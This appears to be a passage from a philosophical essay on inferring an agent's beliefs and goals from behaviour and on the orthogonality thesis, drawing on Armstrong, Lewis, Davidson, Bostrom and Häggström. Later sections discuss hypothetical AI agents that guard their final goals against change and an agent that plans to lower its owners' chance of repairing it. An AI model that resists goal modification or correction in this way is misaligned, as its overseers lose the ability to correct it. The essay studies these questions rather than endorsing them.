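Preferring the simplest account of Nora's behaviour does not rule out the account on which she wants nothing, or the one on which she wants only to do what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Every pair that fits Nora's behaviour lets us compute it, so none can be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. These two accounts add only a few lines to the bare description, so they are about as simple as an account can be.

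We can also reverse any sensible account of Nora's behaviour by adding two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she plans. The signs cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the new account is hardly any longer than the original. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether she wants tea or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about people's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product. All these results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account had the shortest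 program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule it out.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to help Nora. If they assume nothing about how she plans, then whatever they do, her behaviour will fit some reward function by which their choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake they could have made.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as planning well. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because whether Nora wants tea is not obviously a question about what ought to be. We make such assumptions constantly. When a man locks himself out of his house, we assume he didn't want to. People often agree in such judgements, so they must share some assumptions they didn't learn just by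 watching each other.

### What extra assumptions can settle

Economists independently ran into a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of computer scientists. Suppose an agent can be in ten situations, with three possible actions in each. Twenty independent probabilities describe its behaviour, but it takes about 300 numbers to describe its rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads and how much it cares about the future.

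Researchers deal with this by making assumptions about people's beliefs or goals. If we assume that professional tennis players want only to win the game when they serve, we can infer what they believe about serving in different directions. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their rewards. Even then, they have to make another assumption, such as what the reward for one action is in each situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model may fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Researchers can also infer a rational agent's rewards, up to a constant, by observing it in two sufficiently different environments.

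Knowing an agent's goal doesn't always reveal its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that wants as many patients as possible to do well and has correctly learned how they respond to two treatments. Nobody knows what it would do if all the patients also took a drug that gave them healthy blood pressure. These two sets of beliefs both fit the same data:

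| | patients who do well now | with the drug, on one set of beliefs | with the drug, on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

At present the AI should choose treatment 1 whichever set of beliefs it has. With the drug, it would still choose treatment 1 if it had one set, but would switch to treatment 0 if it had the other. We can sometimes rule out particular choices in a new situation, but not in this one.

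Human impatience also makes goals harder to infer from behaviour. Many people would wait an extra day for more money if both dates were a year away, but not if they could have the smaller sum today. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which mistaken assumptions about how people choose led to large errors about their rewards, and better assumptions reduced those errors. So studying how people actually plan can still help, despite the theorems.

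### Can we turn goals into beliefs?

Taylor points out that we could even describe all agents as having the same goal. Each would want to maximise some quantity U, and they would differ only in their beliefs about how much U each action produces. The paperclip agent would believe that U comes from paperclips, and a kind person would believe that it comes from helping people.

Taylor uses this to argue against strong orthogonality, the claim that creating an agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing that goal. Nobody thinks that an intelligent agent could have any beliefs whatsoever without added difficulty. If we can redescribe differences in goals as differences in beliefs, it would be surprising if an agent could have any goal without added difficulty. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of her others, and allows that someone could reply that certain beliefs can vary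 as freely as goals.

Another problem with the argument is that two agents can make the same choice without being equally good at reaching their goals. Suppose that it does rain on half of all days like this one. Iris is then right to take her umbrella. Omar takes his too, but by his own standards taking it is worth 4 on average and leaving it is worth 5, so he would do better to leave it at home. If intelligence is skill at reaching one's goals, Taylor's recipe doesn't guarantee that an agent is equally intelligent under both descriptions, even though it preserves the agent's choices. This matters because strong orthogonality is about how good an agent is at pursuing its goal.

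### One agent or two?

For any credence in rain other than 0 or 1, we can find utilities that lead to the same choices Iris and Omar make, but we have to change the utilities whenever we change the credence. This doesn't show that beliefs and goals combine freely. Free recombination means we can keep the beliefs fixed and vary the goal, and then the choices will often change, as they did in the factory with the worn belt. The expected-utility formula already allowed those combinations, so the umbrella example gives no further evidence for them.

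One might conclude instead that there is no fact about which beliefs and goals an agent has. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats beliefs and goals as a way of describing a system that an observer may choose to adopt. It proves that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial, and there are usually many. Suppose a robot's goal is to post a letter at least once, and it can't tell whether it has succeeded. We can describe it as always believing that it has not yet posted the letter, even after it has, because its further actions matter only in that case. We can also describe it as updating its beliefs in the ordinary way, if we adjust the rest of the description.

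The philosopher Donald Davidson compared different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures. But the hotter of two days is always the same on both scales. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that two sets of probabilities can both fit someone's preferences but differ on which of two things she thinks more likely, for example snow in London and a successful career, or snow in Copenhagen and a successful career. They think she may well have a definite opinion about this, in which case her preferences don't reveal it. Lewis thought that if an interpretation was left this open, we had not yet found all the constraints on it.

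Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics without a view of what it is to have a goal. Suppose that Iris and Omar are computer programs, each with one file of probabilities and another of utilities. If goals are parts of a mechanism, Iris and Omar are two agents with different goals, which we could discover by opening the files. If having a goal is only being disposed to choose in certain ways, the programmers have written the same agent in two ways.

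Looking inside a system can help identify its beliefs and goals, but this requires a theory of what to look for. As Abel and Ho's example of a reward of 7 showed, a stored number is part of a goal only because of how the program uses it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that checks whether changes in a system's internal states are consistent with it having certain beliefs and acting on them in the best way for a certain goal. A system could pass this test for more than one combination of beliefs and goals.

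If a desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, we can rule out that Nora wants to avoid tea, since she knows how to avoid it and never shows any tendency to do so. But this definition doesn't distinguish Iris from Omar, because what a desire disposes someone to do depends on what they believe.

The same is true of the paperclip agent. A machine that fills warehouses with paperclips might want only staples and be wildly wrong about what it is making. To say that it knows physics and wants paperclips, we have to assume that its beliefs roughly fit its evidence, which is one of the constraints that interpretationists propose. Without some such constraint, a purely behavioural view leaves open whether the machine is brilliant or deluded, because it would act the same way in either case.

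## Interpretationism and the limits on which minds make sense

When a machine fills warehouses with paperclips, we assume that it knows roughly what it is making. Interpretationists think that having certain beliefs and desires consists in being best interpreted as having them. If they are right, the rules of good interpretation are conditions for having a mind, as well as a sensible way of guessing what goes on inside one. If those rules forbid some combinations of beliefs and goals, no agent could have those combinations, and free recombination is false.

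### From physical facts to beliefs and desires

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, and what would have happened if things had been different. We have to work out from these facts alone what he believes, what he wants and what he means by his words. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl make it true that he believes one thing rather than another, and wasn't proposing a practical method.

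He suggested six principles, most of them about language. Two matter here. According to the principle of charity, we should take Karl to believe and desire what we think he ought to, with allowances for his life so far. For example, evidence that would have misled us should mislead him too, and he may have learned to like raw eel. According to the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If he raises his arm, then given those beliefs and desires, raising it should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done.

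Lewis's paper grew out of a conversation with Donald Davidson, who thought that being largely rational is part of what it is to have a mind. Davidson also thought that we can identify attitudes only together. We can infer what Karl believes from the sentences he accepts only if we know what they mean, and we learn what they mean partly from what he believes. So we look for an overall theory that makes him consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". On Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's account of Davidson's method, we start by observing which of two sentences Karl would rather have true, without knowing what either means. From many such choices we identify his expression for "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". We then work out which sentences he holds true, and choose the translation that makes as many of them true as possible.

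Daniel Dennett bases his version on prediction. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its code, but can predict its moves by asking what a player who understood the position and wanted to win would do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he counts anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way as having beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses Dennett, Davidson and Lewis among the philosophers who responded to W. V. O. Quine's claim that there is never a single correct account of what someone means and believes.

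### An argument against free recombination

Let B be a complete set of beliefs and G a final goal. An interpretationist could argue:

1. An agent has B and G only if the best interpretation of that agent includes both.
2. The best interpretation makes an agent's attitudes as coherent and reasonable as the facts allow.
3. Some pairs of B and G are so unreasonable that they would never be part of the best interpretation of anyone, even though each could be with a different partner.
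4. So no agent could have those pairs, and free recombination is false.

Premise 2 requires both coherence and reasonable content. Coherence is how well an agent's attitudes fit with each other, with its evidence and with what it does. An agent that wants paperclips, believes that they are made from wire and ignores a free supply of wire is not very coherent. Whether the content is reasonable depends on what the agent believes or wants, however well its attitudes fit together. Davidson asks for both, since Karl should be consistent and also love the good.

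An agent that knows all of physics and wants only paperclips can be coherent. It learns from evidence and chooses the plan it expects to produce the most paperclips, so its actions make sense given its goal. To rule it out, the interpretationist has to say that the goal itself is too strange.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. We would look for something he sees in it, perhaps that it is a symbol or that he enjoys the smell. If he rejects every suggestion, Anscombe thinks we no longer understand what he means by "want". Lewis cites her in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) and writes that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

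Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) makes a similar point in its closing discussion of the content of thought, with a different example. Charity favours interpreting people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The second desire treats similar cases differently for no reason. The desire for mud has a different problem. Mud is an ordinary kind of stuff, but we can't see why anyone would care about it for its own sake. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is no more arbitrary in its structure than wanting as many grandchildren as possible. So if charity excludes the paperclip goal, it must be because, as with mud, we can't see why anyone would care about paperclips for their own sake.

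But for Lewis these are only presumptions, and other facts can override them. He discusses Kripke's example of "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is above some limit. Someone doing ordinary sums intends to add, even if nothing in her head explicitly rules out quadding, because adding is the more natural thing to intend. She could still decide to start quadding tomorrow, but she would have to say or think something that doesn't fit an intention to add. By the same reasoning, a man could crave mud if enough of what he did and thought fitted that desire better than any other. Anscombe herself allows that if a man fetched odd objects, kept them near him and guarded them, we could recognise that he wanted to own them.

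Suppose nobody could crave mud for its own sake, whatever they believed. That would be an exception to claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. It wouldn't refute free recombination, which is only about goals that some possible agent has. To refute free recombination, we need a goal that makes sense with some beliefs but not with others. For example, a widow might treasure, for its own sake, a saucer of mud from the field where her husband died. The same desire might be unintelligible in someone who believed the mud had no connection with anybody.

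### Thirty years of paperclip factories

The principle of charity can favor attributing an odd goal, because we should avoid attributing absurd beliefs as well as absurd goals. A machine might spend thirty years building ever more efficient paperclip factories, though hardly anyone buys the paperclips. If we said that it wanted money, which is a goal we can understand, we would also have to say that it believes unsold paperclips are profitable, despite thirty years of accounts that show the opposite. That belief would be strange in a machine that predicts the price of steel and the wear on its equipment very accurately. It is simpler to accept that the machine wants to make paperclips.

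We should also ask what the machine would do if it learned something new. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, points out that someone can be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because of how he would react to a red nose and silly shoes. In Lewis's 1983 version of the theory, an interpretation has to fit such dispositions. Simplifying Elliott's reconstruction, credences P and a utility function U fit an agent only if:

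for every possible body of evidence e, after learning e the agent would do what maximises expected utility, given P(· | e) and U

Here P(· | e) is the agent's credences after taking e into account. For the machine, the two interpretations lead to different predictions:

| What the machine learns | If it wants only money | If it wants only paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| staples now earn ten times as much | it switches to staples | it carries on, unless the profit would pay for more paperclips |
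| the state will pay it to close for good | it closes if the price is right | it refuses |
| a new process doubles output, but nobody will buy the extra | it ignores the process | it adopts the process |

If the machine would do what the last column predicts, it doesn't want only money.

Someone who insists that the machine has a kind goal can still explain its behavior by attributing different beliefs to it. Perhaps it wants people to be happy, and has been certain from the start that every paperclip makes somebody happier in a way that nobody can detect. No evidence could shake this belief, so the interpretation fits everything the machine would ever do. We then have to choose between this interpretation and one that gives the machine sensible beliefs but an odd goal. Lewis's principles count against both, since they limit what people want and which hypotheses people find plausible before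 seeing any evidence. Lewis gives no rule for weighing an odd goal against an odd belief. But the odd goal seems the better choice, because if we could invent an undetectable benefit for any agent, we could say that a torturer was only trying to make his victims happy.

The presumption against odd goals may also be weaker for machines. Elliott notes that when Lewis asks us to interpret Karl as sharing our basic values, both we and Karl are human. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic values. Lewis wrote that there might soon be artificial intelligences with states that play the roles of belief and desire. An interpreter of such a system would have less reason to expect its basic values to be like ours.

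### What Lewis did not say

Elliott argues that many philosophers have misunderstood Lewis, partly because they rely on the 1974 paper. One supposed mistake is to think that the best interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible. Lewis thought that in our everyday understanding of each other, which he called folk psychology, we assume only "near-enough rationality". We know that people make mistakes, so an interpretation can make Karl too rational. How well an interpretation fits the causes and effects of his inner states matters most. The reasonableness of his beliefs and desires mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. So premise 2 is stronger than anything Lewis held.

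He didn't accept premise 1 either. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of this model. In a defective calculator, the state may do something else, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that normally plays the role of a desire for fame in human beings, even if this desire makes no sense of his own behaviour.

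This gives some unexpected support to free recombination. A combination of beliefs and goals that would never make sense of an individual might still occur in an unusual member of a species. Suppose one brain state normally plays the role of a kind person's beliefs, and another normally plays the role of a love of paperclips. Somebody with a damaged brain could perhaps be in both. But Lewis thinks such cases must be rare, and he usually treats a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state. He leaves open whether that state divides into smaller ones. If it doesn't, we can't combine the beliefs from one system with the goals from another. These cases also don't support claim 4, because an agent whose love of paperclips never affects what it does isn't good at getting paperclips.

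An interpretationist doesn't have to reject Hume's dictum. Lewis says in *Reduction of Mind* that the necessity is only verbal. The brain state that we call a desire for fame could have existed without its usual causes and effects, but then it would not have deserved that name.

### Do the physical facts settle what Karl thinks?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any interpreter could succeed. Interpretationists have hoped to use theorems like Savage's, which derive probabilities and utilities from preferences. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem doesn't narrow down a person's beliefs enough, relies on conditions that no real person meets, or requires information that an interpreter couldn't get from the physical facts.

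Jeffrey's theory, on which Lewis and Davidson relied, doesn't determine a person's beliefs precisely enough, and Savage's requires preferences about impossible acts. James Joyce repairs Jeffrey's theory by adding facts about which things the person thinks more likely, but the interpreter was supposed to discover those facts. Richard Bradley instead adds preferences about conditionals. For example, a guest might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers.

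Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to derive beliefs from preferences alone. The theorems give conditions under which preferences are enough to determine beliefs, but a person can have beliefs without meeting those conditions. Lewis's interpreter can also use Karl's evidence, how his states change as he learns, and the presumption that his attitudes are reasonable.

Elliott adds that we can't infer preferences from choices alone. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path when another cyclist comes straight at him. He would rather change lanes than keep going, and would rather keep going than stop. But if he found that he couldn't change lanes, he might still stop, because he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't change lanes either. We can't interpret his choice without knowing what he has just learned.

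This is a good defence of Lewis against the charge that he relied on the theorems, but it doesn't show that the physical facts settle what Karl thinks. Lewis only sketched his principles, and nobody has shown that the full set would leave a single best interpretation. If Karl has definite attitudes that even the best interpreter couldn't determine, premise 1 is false. Interpretationists can say instead that where the best interpretations differ, there is no definite fact about what Karl thinks. Lewis suggests that we might then attribute to him only the attitudes they all include or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them includes. On the more daring option, a pair is impossible only if no interpretation that includes it is ever best or tied for best.

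### Irrational parts of the mind

*Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (Gibson 2010) argues against premise 2. Gibson claims that a mind could contain a module, roughly a component with its own function, that is too irrational for any charitable interpretation. His example is based on the id, Freud's name for the part of the mind that contains our most primitive wishes. Freud thought that a hungry baby may hallucinate being fed. The wish then produces something like a belief that it has come true, even though the baby has no evidence for this and gets no milk.

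Gibson's argument doesn't depend on Freud being right. Davidson and others say that anything with beliefs and desires must, by the nature of those states, be largely rational. If so, a mind with such a module should be impossible, but it isn't obviously impossible. They could reply that only whole people have beliefs and desires, so the requirement of rationality doesn't apply inside a module, but Gibson rejects this. The example is less of a problem for Lewis, who asks only for near-enough rationality and allows for a madman whose mental states have completely abnormal causes and effects.

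If Gibson is right, minds can be less coherent than Davidson thought, so more combinations of attitudes are possible. But the paperclip agent's possibility doesn't depend on this, because its beliefs and actions already fit its goal.

### Sentences in the head

Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires are sentences in a language of thought, which the brain stores in something like a belief box and a desire box. The sentences get their meanings from causal links to things in the world. On this view, an agent wants paperclips if the right sentence is in its desire box, whether or not we find that reasonable. If this view is right, Premise 1 is false, and we would naturally expect that any sentence could go in the desire box, whatever was in the belief box.

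Coherence still matters on this view, because a stored sentence, like a stored reward, expresses a goal only if it tends to guide action together with the agent's beliefs. But there seems to be no similar requirement that the goal be sensible.

Lewis thought that there might well be such sentences in the brain, but that our ordinary idea of belief doesn't depend on them. He compared the contents of beliefs to temperatures. A glass of water at 20 degrees doesn't have the number 20 written in it. We use numbers because the relations between them match the relations of hotter and colder, and in the same way we use contents to keep track of what a state of mind does. He was still a realist about the inner states, and didn't think that talk of beliefs was just a convenient way to describe behaviour.

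In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls this the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows. An internalist strategy explains what we think by what goes on inside us. This one also eases the problem of copying a physicist's beliefs into a different environment. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both believe that the stuff they have heard called "water" falls from clouds. If beliefs like this are the basic ones, as Lewis thought, a copy of the physicist's knowledge could keep its basic content even in surroundings without steel.

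### Pairs that no interpreter would choose

Lewis's tie-breaking rule may exclude a few pairs of beliefs and goals. Suppose Karl gives money to a project in a distant country and will never learn what it builds. Everything he has heard suggests gardens. On the ordinary interpretation, he thinks there is a 75% chance of gardens, which he values at 10, and a 25% chance of torture chambers, which he values at −10. Giving then has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, and keeping his money has a value of 0. On a perverse interpretation, he thinks there is a 75% chance of torture chambers, which he values at 10, and a 25% chance of gardens, which he values at −10. Giving again has an expected value of 5.

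Lewis proves that swaps of this kind never affect how well an interpretation fits, as long as they involve possibilities that differ in neither Karl's evidence nor his behaviour. The two interpretations therefore fit equally well, and the ordinary one is better because it is more reasonable. If Karl had refused to pay, we might have explained this by either the odd belief or the odd desire, since paying would score −5 given just one of them, but we would never need both. So an agent may have either the belief or the desire, but not both, unless, as with quadding, the agent said or thought something that the ordinary interpretation didn't fit.

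Beliefs about oneself provide a clearer case. Suppose a nurse believes that she has spent thirty years relieving pain, that she has never tried to make a paperclip, and that she never would, however easy it was. Apart from Lewis's rare exceptions, no agent could have exactly these beliefs and have paperclips as its only final goal. If the beliefs are true, the agent has no disposition to bring about what it supposedly wants, so no interpreter would say that it wants paperclips. If they are false, and the agent sees itself making paperclips every day, no interpreter would say that it has the nurse's beliefs.

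So an interpretationist should reject free recombination as it stands, since a complete set of beliefs includes beliefs about what one does and would do. Its defenders can limit the claim to beliefs about everything else. An agent could have the nurse's knowledge of medicine, and even her beliefs about how her patients feel, and use them only to get more paperclips. To rule out that agent too, an interpretationist would have to show that some other interpretation was always better, even for a machine that had spent thirty years building paperclip factories.

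## Goals that work against the intelligence of their holder

Even defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept some exceptions to it. Bostrom writes that every pairing of intelligence and goal is logically possible "modulo some weak constraints". Armstrong, whose *General Purpose Intelligence* calls the thesis false if we take it literally, gives a longer list of goals that he thinks it shouldn't cover. Their examples fail in different ways:

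| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| no such agent can exist | a very simple system with a goal too complicated for its memory |
| the agent doesn't stay intelligent | a brilliant agent with an urgent wish to be stupid |
| the agent could hardly have become intelligent | the same wish in an agent that had to make itself brilliant |
| the agent is very slow | an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is |

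The system with too little memory is a clear exception to claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The brilliant agent that wants to be stupid is an exception only to claim 5, that an agent can keep its combination of intelligence and goal.

### Goals that are too big or too slow

Bostrom points out that a goal takes up memory, and that an agent has a goal only if the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power. Storing a legal code doesn't give a computer the goal of obeying it. These constraints mainly affect simple systems, but Armstrong gives the example of a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, which would be too big for any agent we can realistically imagine.

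He thinks that an agent that took twenty years to check its goal couldn't function as an intelligent being either. That depends on how often it has to check. Suppose it wants paperclips if the answer to some enormous calculation is odd, and staples if the answer is even. It can buy steel and build factories while the calculation runs, since it will need them either way. The delay would stop it from functioning only if it could do nothing useful until it knew the answer.

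### Wanting to be stupid

According to Armstrong, an agent that wants to be much less efficient might start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay at that level for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. With that goal, it would never have begun to improve itself. But somebody else could have built it, or it could have acquired the goal through some fault after becoming intelligent.

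The desire in Bostrom's example is urgent, but a patient agent might stay intelligent for much longer. Suppose an agent wants to be stupid for as many of the next thousand years as possible. If it destroys its own intelligence today, there is a 50% chance that its owners will permanently repair it after a year, so it can expect about 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500 years of stupidity. If it first spends ten years reducing the chance of repair to 1%, it can expect about 0.99 × 990 = 980 years, so it does better by staying intelligent for those ten years.

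An agent that wants a universe without minds is a harder case, because it can't fully achieve its goal while its own mind exists. But it has strong reason to stay intelligent until all other minds are gone, and perhaps much longer, in case new ones evolve. It might keep both its intelligence and its goal for billions of years, in which case it would hardly matter to anyone else that the goal was eventually self-defeating.

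Goals that have nothing to do with intelligence can also lead an agent to give it up. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent that has reliable advisers, or already has what it wanted, may likewise find that its intelligence uses more resources than the benefits justify. So Armstrong's rule, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, doesn't exclude every goal that could undermine that intelligence.

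The rule may also exclude some harmless goals. One of Armstrong's examples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. It could pretend to be inefficient, and pretending convincingly might take a great deal of intelligence.

### Goals about proofs and goals about goals

Armstrong's most technical example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of "the being I would be if I were more intelligent". In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that covers enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. If everything an agent could prove followed from such axioms, there would be a true statement it could never prove, called its Gödel statement.

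Suppose the agent's more intelligent self could prove everything the agent can. That self can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the agent can't prove it either. If the agent becomes more intelligent, "the being I would be if I were more intelligent" refers to a still more intelligent being, with a different Gödel statement. So the agent fails at its goal however intelligent it becomes.

But this shows only that the agent can't achieve the goal, not that it can't have the goal. Armstrong himself says in a footnote that an agent could have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic. Intelligent geometers spent two thousand years looking for a way to trisect every angle with a compass and straightedge. Similarly, a brilliant agent could spend its life trying to prove the wrong Gödel statement.

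A better example of an impossible pairing, from Arbital, is making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". An agent whose only final goal was to make paperclips would value them for their own sake, so it couldn't meet this condition. The problem is that the goal specifies how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve. Arbital's version of the thesis is meant to cover only goals that don't specify how the agent must think.

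Other goals disappear once the agent achieves them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion. Such an agent can certainly exist, since some people want to become kinder. But if it succeeds and cares only about other people from then on, it no longer has its original goal.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) treats self-referential contradictions as one of four challenges to Bostrom's framework and concludes that the challenges are far from conclusive.

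### Preferences that go round in circles

An agent's preferences can also conflict with one another. Consider again the agent that prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips, and suppose it will always pay one unit of money to exchange a box of something for a box of something it prefers. It starts with a box of paperclips and 10 units:

| Trade | What it has afterwards | Money left |
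|---|---|---|
| none yet | paperclips | 10 |
| paperclips for pins | pins | 9 |
| pins for staples | staples | 8 |
| staples for paperclips | paperclips | 7 |

It has paid 3 units to get back the box it started with, and a trader could repeat this until the money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign paperclips a higher number than staples, staples a higher number than pins, and pins a higher number than paperclips.

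Incoherent beliefs can lead to a similar trap. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. He will pay 6 units for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, and 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't. He has then spent 12 and is certain to get back only 10.

Taylor argues against orthogonality on grounds like these. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, including one that rules out circular preferences, chooses as if maximising expected utility. Taylor argues that unintelligent agents are usually far from this ideal and that very intelligent ones would come close to it, since they would otherwise be open to money pumps. If so, high intelligence does not combine easily with incoherent preferences, nor low intelligence with coherent ones. Taylor concludes that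 strong orthogonality is false, and that even the weak version is in doubt because incoherence limits how intelligent an agent can be.

But avoiding money pumps doesn't always require coherence. Suppose the trader offers the three exchanges in order and leaves as soon as the agent refuses one. An agent that thinks ahead will pay one unit for the pins and then stop, because the other two trades would bring it back to paperclips, which it likes less than pins. Bostrom adds that agents who don't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or who refuse to bet at all, lose little by having some incoherent beliefs, and save the effort of removing them.

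Even if intelligence pushes agents towards coherence, this affects the form of their preferences more than what they want. An agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible already has coherent preferences, because it always prefers more paperclips to fewer. So does an agent that wants as little suffering as possible. An agent with circular preferences, which prefers pins to paperclips, paperclips to staples, and staples to pins, can become coherent by reversing any one of the three. If it starts to prefer paperclips to pins, its favourite will be paperclips. Reversing one of the others would make its favourite staples or pins. Greater intelligence may give it a reason to reverse one of these preferences, but no reason to choose one reversal over another.

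Taylor would accept some of this, and says that the theory of ideal agents leaves the utility function open. But Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, without leading all agents to the same ones. That is a problem for claim 5, at least for agents that start out as confused as most people are, though not for an agent that was coherent from the start.

The critic on Arbital who gave the example of circular preferences thinks there is probably a theorem showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem may be the closest we have, but it doesn't rule out the paperclip goal or any other goal that a utility function can express.

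### Gandhi and the pill

Defenders of orthogonality support claim 5 by arguing that intelligent agents usually have a reason to protect their goals. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a paperclip-maximiser would refuse to turn itself into an agent that wants everyone to be happy, because that agent would make fewer paperclips.

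In general, an agent with utility function U has a reason to replace it with V only if

E(U | it adopts V) > E(U | it keeps U)

where E is the expected value. U appears on both sides because the agent is still using its old goal when it makes the decision. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep the goal, however well it would do by the standards of V.

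Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes an objection from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asks why a highly intelligent agent can't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch to it. Häggström replies that an agent that switched for this reason would have had a different goal all along, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

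This reply makes goal preservation partly a matter of definition. We could redescribe any change of mind in the same way, so no change would ever count as an intelligent agent giving up its final goal for a better one. The argument is more informative when we already know how an agent makes decisions. If an agent chooses whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it can rewrite its own program, we can predict that it will usually keep that decision rule.

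Bostrom thinks that for some agents, keeping their goals would matter even more than survival. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as something with the same goal does.

### When an agent should change its goal

Bostrom lists four kinds of case where the inequality can favour a change.

An agent can have reason to change its own goal when part of the goal takes up too much memory. Suppose a clause about how to count paperclips made of antimatter takes up memory that the agent could use to make 100 more paperclips. If the clause has a one in a million chance of ever mattering, and would then make a difference of a million paperclips, keeping it is worth only one paperclip on average, so the agent should delete it. An agent can also have reason to change its goals when it has a goal about them, such as the wish to become compassionate.

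In the remaining two cases, other agents can see what the agent wants. They may refuse to deal with it unless they can trust it, which gives it a reason to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal. Or they may prefer it to have a different goal and reward or punish it accordingly. In an example of Häggström's, a more powerful AI tells a paperclip-maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The more powerful AI will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

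Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an agent can't always do as well by acting on a new goal while keeping its old one, because others may be able to tell the difference. They also show that a series of sensible changes can end badly by the agent's original standards. For example, a paperclip-maximiser and a thumbtack-maximiser form an alliance and seal it by both adopting the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they come to share its tastes.

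Suppose war would leave 20 million paperclips and 20 million thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 100 million thumbtacks. By the goal they now share, war is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. So they give in, and the former paperclip-maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by agreeing to the alliance only on condition that any later change also be good by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

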